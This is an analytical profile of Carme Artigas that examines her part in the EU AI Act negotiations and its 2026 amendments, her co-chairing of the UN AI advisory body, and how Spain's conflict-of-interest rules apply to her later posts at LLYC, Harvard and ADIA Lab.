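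Some of her claims about the Act's influence are much weaker. In September 2024 she told a technology conference that more than 60 countries had followed Europe's path, "among them China or the United States" (Newsbook's *Hay que garantizar que los beneficios de la IA impacten* (2024)). China's binding rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, before Europe had a deal, and the United States had no comparable federal law. On the night of the deal, Benifei more carefully described the Act as the first "horizontal" AI legislation, meaning that it covers many sectors at once.

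### The loopholes

Digital rights groups objected before the talks ended. The Council was pressing Parliament to accept a package on police powers, which Daniel Leufer of Access Now called "an absolute disgrace". After the deal, Aida Ponce Del Castillo, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, argued against it on broader grounds in Social Europe's *The AI Act*.

She argued that new "filter" conditions would let companies take systems out of the high-risk category. A firm selling recruitment software, for instance, might say that its product only sorts applications and doesn't affect who gets the job. She also pointed out that the ban on reading workers' emotions had an exception for safety, such as detecting a driver who is falling asleep, and asked what else would count as safety. Because small companies would face lower maximum fines, she thought large ones might pass their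 riskiest projects to start-ups.

The filter is the most serious of these problems, since the high-risk rules are the core of the Act and companies have an interest in avoiding them. Her conclusion that the Act is "a deregulatory regulation" is harder to defend. The Act added duties and bans where the EU had no general AI law, even if they were weaker than she wanted.

At the midnight press conference, Artigas and the other negotiators defended the deal as a balance between innovation and protection. She repeated this in her 2024 essay, saying she had faced pressure both from people who would limit innovation to overprotect the public and from people who wanted no rules. Her account of the lobbying may be accurate, but criticism from both sides doesn't show that a compromise is right. She also doesn't discuss the police exceptions in the essay, though they were rights groups' main objection.

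### The Act after the 2026 amendments

In the same essay, Artigas praised the Act for including a mechanism to keep up with technology without a new law. The mechanism covers only some details, and the EU had to amend the Act itself within two years. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, partly because member states had been slow to prepare (Euronews, *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, 2025). Spain was less to blame for this, since it had approved the statute of its supervisor, AESIA, in 2023.

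Negotiators failed to reach a deal on 28 April 2026 but reached one on 7 May (Roccia, *A view from Brussels*). The amendments delayed many high-risk rules, including those for biometrics and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (VOV World, *EU countries reach preliminary agreement on eased AI regulations*). They also removed industrial machinery from the Act, leaving it to that sector's own law.

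Although other changes weakened the Act, the EU also banned, at Spain's proposal, AI systems that create sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. La Moncloa announced that Spain had also helped to keep a simplified register of systems exempted from the high-risk category, which should make misuse of this exemption easier to detect. The amendments were due to enter into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. When most of the Act began to apply days later, new transparency duties took effect, but protections against AI tools used in employment and migration did not (de la Serna, *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general*, 2026).

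Artigas has continued to argue for firm regulation. In September 2026, in *La IA se ha caído de un guindo*, whose title uses a Spanish idiom for naivety, she accused the AI industry of pretending to have just discovered risks it had known about for years while avoiding oversight. A month later she told the Spanish magazine Agenda Pública that Europe could regulate foreign technology companies despite depending on them: "We depend on the energy companies and we also regulate them." The comparison is only partly convincing, because an American AI company can withhold a new model from Europe, whereas an electricity company can't move its European power stations elsewhere. Artigas seems aware of this, since she also wants the EU to choose which parts of the AI supply chain to control, particularly energy and industrial data.

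### Leaving the government

In November 2023 Sánchez formed a new government and moved digital policy from Calviño's economy ministry to a new Ministry of Digital Transformation. Its minister was José Luis Escrivá, an economist who had previously run social security. Artigas had worked under him for barely two weeks when the final trilogue began.

On 19 December, eleven days after the deal, she announced that she was leaving. The Council of Ministers ended her term on 27 December, four days before the end of Spain's presidency. The decree in the Boletín Oficial del Estado includes thanks for her services but no reason for her departure. It uses the word *cese*, which can refer to either a resignation or a dismissal. She doesn't explain the decision in her 2024 essay either.

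The timing suggests that she stayed to finish the negotiation and then left. The United Nations had also appointed her to its advisory body on AI in October, so she had other work waiting. Alternatively, Escrivá may have wanted his own team. On 9 January 2024 the government replaced her with María Teresa (Mayte) Ledo, according to the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 40/2024* (2024). Ledo was an economist who had managed costs and investments at the bank BBVA and had until then been Escrivá's chief of staff, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Clara Mapelli y Mayte Ledo, nuevas secretarias de Estado* (2024). Choosing such a close aide shows that Escrivá wanted someone he knew in the post, but not that he pushed Artigas out, since any minister with a vacancy might do the same.

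## United Nations, academic and advisory roles since 2023

On 26 October 2023, before Artigas left the government that December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named her co-chair of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 39 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The other co-chair was James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google. Guterres asked the group how countries should govern AI internationally. Its members served in a personal capacity and could only make recommendations.

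For about six weeks, until the deal of 8 December, Artigas negotiated the AI Act for 27 governments while co-leading a supposedly independent UN body with an executive of a company that the Act would regulate. Neither role was secret, and a body without members from government or industry would have known less about those fields. But OpenAI and Microsoft also had people on it, so its recommendations are best read as positions that insiders could agree on.

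### Seven proposals and what became of them

The body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024. The report's main argument is that most of the world has no say in how AI is governed. It compares seven international initiatives, including the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley declaration, and finds that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, took part in none of them. Only seven countries took part in all of them, but one initiative was a statement by G7 ministers, which no other country could have joined, so this figure is much weaker evidence for the argument than the 118 excluded countries.

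Governments took up some of the report's seven proposals in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement that the UN General Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024.

| Proposal | What followed |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel on AI | The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed 40 members in February 2026 |
| Policy dialogue, twice a year | The General Assembly created a yearly dialogue in August 2025 |
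| Exchange for technical standards | The compact calls on standards bodies to work together |
| Network for training and expertise | The compact encourages partnerships between countries |
| Global fund for AI | The compact asks the Secretary-General for ideas on voluntary funding |
| Framework for AI training data | The compact asks a UN commission to form a working group on data governance |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | The UN opened a broader office for digital and emerging technologies in 2025 |

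The panel and the dialogue are the clearest results. The panel's scientists are to publish a yearly summary of research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, without telling governments what to do. Governments, companies and other groups then discuss AI policy at the dialogue. The General Assembly scheduled the dialogue's first session for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI.

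The General Assembly adopted the compact, which governments had negotiated themselves, rather than the report. Promotional biographies exaggerate what happened to the report. According to Artigas's speaker biography for the South Summit conference, the General Assembly "adopted" it in September 2024, and Santander's profile describes it as approved and already being implemented. Drafts of the compact from the spring of 2024 already included a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue, months before the final report came out. The interim report that Artigas's group published in December 2023 may well have influenced those drafts, but it was not the only source of the ideas.

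### Her argument for global rules

Artigas sees the AI Act as a first step. The title of her 2024 essay translates as "From the European AI Regulation towards the necessary global governance". The existing harms she stresses often cross borders. A deepfake made in one country can mislead voters in another within minutes. The EU can fine a company that breaks its rules in Europe, but those fines do little for a country with no AI law and a market too small to pressure the company.

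In September 2026 she complained that the industry had long known about the risks it was now announcing, which fits the same argument. If companies decide when the public hears about a danger, governments need an independent source of evidence. The scientific panel is meant to be one, but it can do only part of that job because it has no right to inspect a company's unreleased models or internal tests.

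Artigas argues that a country can regulate and still innovate, in response to the charge that regulation slows innovation. As Secretary of State, she presented Spain as both a leader in ethical AI and a good place to invest. In March 2023, when the Abu Dhabi research institute ADIA Lab agreed to open its European headquarters in Granada, she said Spain was "becoming a pole of attraction for talent and investment" (La Moncloa's *ADIA Lab chooses Spain as its European headquarters* (2023)). Nadia Calviño, her minister, argued that Spain's new science law gave researchers stability and certainty.

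ADIA Lab's arrival is poor evidence that AI regulation attracts investment, although predictable rules can do so because companies dislike having to guess what a government will prohibit. The AI Act was still a draft, and the agreement followed from a pact that Pedro Sánchez and the president of the United Arab Emirates had signed in February 2022. The arrival also does not address small firms' most common complaint, which is about the cost of complying with rules rather than uncertainty about them.

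### Objections to the UN route

The most basic objection to the UN plan is that it is not binding. The compact is not a treaty, the panel's reports do not bind governments, and the dialogue cannot impose anything on a country or a company. *Governing AI for Humanity* did not propose an international agency with inspectors, like the one for nuclear energy, though it left open the possibility of one if the risks became more serious. Artigas's support for the plan is therefore hard to reconcile with her view that voluntary codes are insufficient. She could fairly reply that governments would not have accepted an agency in 2024, and that they have to agree on the facts before they can agree on rules.

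The panel is less like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, than supporters' frequent comparisons suggest. Climate scientists publish most of their data, whereas much of the best evidence about advanced AI belongs to the companies that build it. Climate science also changes slowly enough for a long review to remain useful, but several generations of AI models came out in the 28 months between the UN setting up Artigas's group and appointing the panel.

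After the Bletchley meeting in 2023, a group of governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report. The report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, already summarises research on the risks of advanced AI. The UN panel has a wider remit and gives poorer countries more say, but it could repeat much of the same work.

Rivalry between the great powers is the hardest problem. In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. China voted in favour but had also proposed a separate world organisation for AI cooperation, based in Shanghai. A panel that the United States rejects can still help a health ministry in Kenya or Peru decide which systems to buy. It is much less likely to restrain the most powerful models, because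 American companies build most of them.

### Harvard

Artigas is a senior fellow at the Belfer Center, a research centre on science and international affairs at Harvard's Kennedy School. According to South Summit's biography, she researches AI and geopolitics there. An undated report by the news agency EFE, published in El Cronista, links the fellowship to a planned chair in technology and geopolitics.

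Sources disagree on when the fellowship began. The Belfer Center gives no date, while Santander's profile gives October 2023, when Artigas was still in government. EFE's report suggests a later start, since it presents the fellowship as news and describes her as a former Secretary of State. Her UN appointment was also in October 2023, so Santander may have confused the two. Spanish law makes that date even less likely, because senior officials must work full-time for the state. They may not even teach at a university unpaid, according to *FAQ sobre la gestión de conflictos de intereses*, the official guide from the government's conflict-of-interest office (Oficina de Conflictos de Intereses). A company announcement listed the post on 10 September 2024, so she most likely started between January and September of that year.

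### Back to LLYC

That announcement came from the public affairs consultancy LLYC, whose advisory board she had joined in 2018. She resigned in 2020 to enter government and returned in September 2024 (LLYC (2024)). The board helps LLYC's managers spot trends that could affect clients' results, and Artigas advises on technology. On her return, she said technology was "redefining the rules of the business game at an unprecedented speed" and that she hoped to help clients deal with it.

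She rejoined less than nine months after leaving office and nine days before her UN group published its final report, so she briefly advised both the UN and a consultancy on AI. The UN allowed its advisers to hold other jobs, as Manyika did at Google. Still, public affairs firms help companies deal with governments and new laws, and few people know more than Artigas about how the EU reached its compromises on AI. Her appointment was not unusual, as two former ministers, Ramón Jáuregui and Íñigo de la Serna, joined the same board in 2024.

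### What former officials may do

Article 15 of Spain's law on senior officials bars them for two years after leaving office from working for a private organisation affected by a decision they took part in, or for another company in the same group (Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Ley 3/2015, de 30 de marzo, reguladora del ejercicio del alto cargo* (2015)). For Artigas, this period ran from 27 December 2023 to 27 December 2025.

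The law defines taking part narrowly, as signing a required report, an administrative decision or an equivalent private-law act concerning the company, or voting on or proposing such a decision in a committee. A subordinate's signature counts if the official delegated the power to sign. For example, a Secretary of State who lets a deputy sign a software contract still can't join the supplier afterwards.

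The exception for people returning to a former employer applies only if the new job isn't directly related to their public duties and gives them no power over decisions affecting their old office. Artigas's technology role at LLYC is close to her former duties, so the exception probably wouldn't cover her. She would need it only if she had taken part in a decision affecting LLYC, and neither the company's announcement nor her official record mentions one.

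During the two years, a former official must declare each new private activity before starting it and wait for the conflict-of-interest office to approve it. The office asks the person's old department for a report and has a month to decide. If it thinks the job would break the rules, it must hear from the official and the employer before deciding. Penalties include a five-to-ten-year ban from public office. The office publishes its approvals on the government's transparency portal. LLYC's announcement does not mention an approval, but companies are not required to mention it.

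These rules apply to decisions about particular companies, so on a plain reading they do not cover work on a general law. An official could spend months negotiating a law for every AI company in Europe and then advise any of them, as long as no separate decision had concerned that company. In Artigas's case, the rules therefore leave out the most valuable part of her experience.

### A refusal over Airbus

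The conflict-of-interest office appears to have turned down at least one of her requests. In January 2025 Spain's transparency council ruled on a complaint from someone seeking documents about a former official who wanted to work for Airbus Defence and Space. The ruling, the Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno's *Resolución reclamación art. 24 LTAIBG* (2025), records that the office had refused permission. The published text hides the official's name except in one passage, which refers to "Sra. Artigas brugal". Both surnames match Carme Artigas's, so she is almost certainly the official.

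The applicant first requested the documents on 30 May 2024 and asked then why the office had refused, which suggests that the refusal came within about five months of Artigas's departure. The ruling doesn't explain the refusal. Under article 15, the likely reason is that she had taken part in a decision affecting Airbus or another company in its group, but it is unclear which decision. The transparency council ordered the ministry to give the applicant the final refusal and the reports behind it.

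None of this shows wrongdoing. Artigas asked for permission, as the law requires, and the biographies from Santander and South Summit list no job at Airbus. The refusal is unusual, though. The office found only 10 cases of incompatibility between January 2015 and July 2021, according to La Marea's *La Oficina de Conflicto de Intereses solo emite 10 casos de incompatibilidad* (2021). Between 2006 and 2019 it granted 525 authorisations to 295 former officials. The periods differ, so these figures don't give a refusal rate, but they show that approval is normal.

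### From signing with ADIA Lab to joining it

Artigas had dealt directly with ADIA Lab while in office, signing the agreement on its Granada headquarters for the Spanish government in March 2023. Horst Simon, ADIA Lab's director, signed for the institute. The agreement runs for four years and can be extended for another four. It covers research in public health, the economics of climate change, the digital economy, high-performance computing, and AI whose decisions people can understand.

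ADIA Lab studies data and computing and is funded by the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, which invests money for Abu Dhabi's government. A year after the signing, the institute had started its five research programmes and was planning three events in Granada, but it had no permanent building there. It had identified a former hospital as a possible site, subject to a public tender (ADIA Lab (2024)). It also said it had received no money from any Spanish authority and never would. But Spain's government contributed indirectly by promising to fund Spanish researchers working with the institute and to make the national supercomputing network available under the agreement.

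Artigas later became a fellow of the institute. South Summit's biography calls her a senior fellow working on AI ethics, but ADIA Lab's *Fellowship*, the better source because it is the institute's own list, includes her among the visiting fellows. Visiting fellows come for shorter periods and contribute to seminars, summer schools and joint research, whereas ADIA Lab expected its senior fellows to carry out a research project and publish a paper. *Fellowship* gives her affiliation as the United Nations, although her advisory group had finished its work.

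The start date of her fellowship is unclear. ADIA Lab's profile of Artigas, written while she was UN co-chair and after she had left the government, doesn't mention a fellowship. South Summit's biography mentions both the fellowship and a 2025 award, so it dates from 2025 or later. The institute listed her as a fellow by May 2026. She probably joined between 2024 and early 2026, so it is uncertain whether the two-year limit still applied.

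She needed permission only if she joined by 27 December 2025 and the fellowship counted as a private activity. In that case, the conflict-of-interest office would have had to decide whether the Granada agreement was the kind of decision that article 15 covers, and whether an institute financed by a government fund is a private organisation. Neither answer is obvious. ADIA Lab doesn't mention an authorisation, but that isn't evidence that she broke the rules.

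### Should officials make such moves?

There is a good case for letting people like Artigas return to their profession after leaving government. She brought experience that few civil servants had, and the government could dismiss her at any time. Such people would be less willing to serve if they could not go back. Research institutes and companies also benefit from someone who can explain how a law came about and what its drafters intended.

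There can be cause for concern even if no one broke the law. An official who expects to need a job may go easier on a possible employer, and a company may hire a former official for contacts as much as for knowledge. The first concern is weak in the case of ADIA Lab. Spain and the Emirates had agreed to cooperate a year before she signed, at a level well above hers, and a short-term fellowship would be a small reward for bringing a research centre to Granada. There is also no evidence that anyone discussed a fellowship with her in 2023.

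The concern about contacts is more reasonable, particularly at LLYC, whose clients may want to influence the laws she helped to write. Artigas could do much to address it by disclosing when her posts began, whether they are paid, and any authorisations she received. Spain could also require former officials to disclose which clients they advise on laws they negotiated. That would close part of the gap in article 15 without keeping people like Artigas out of government.
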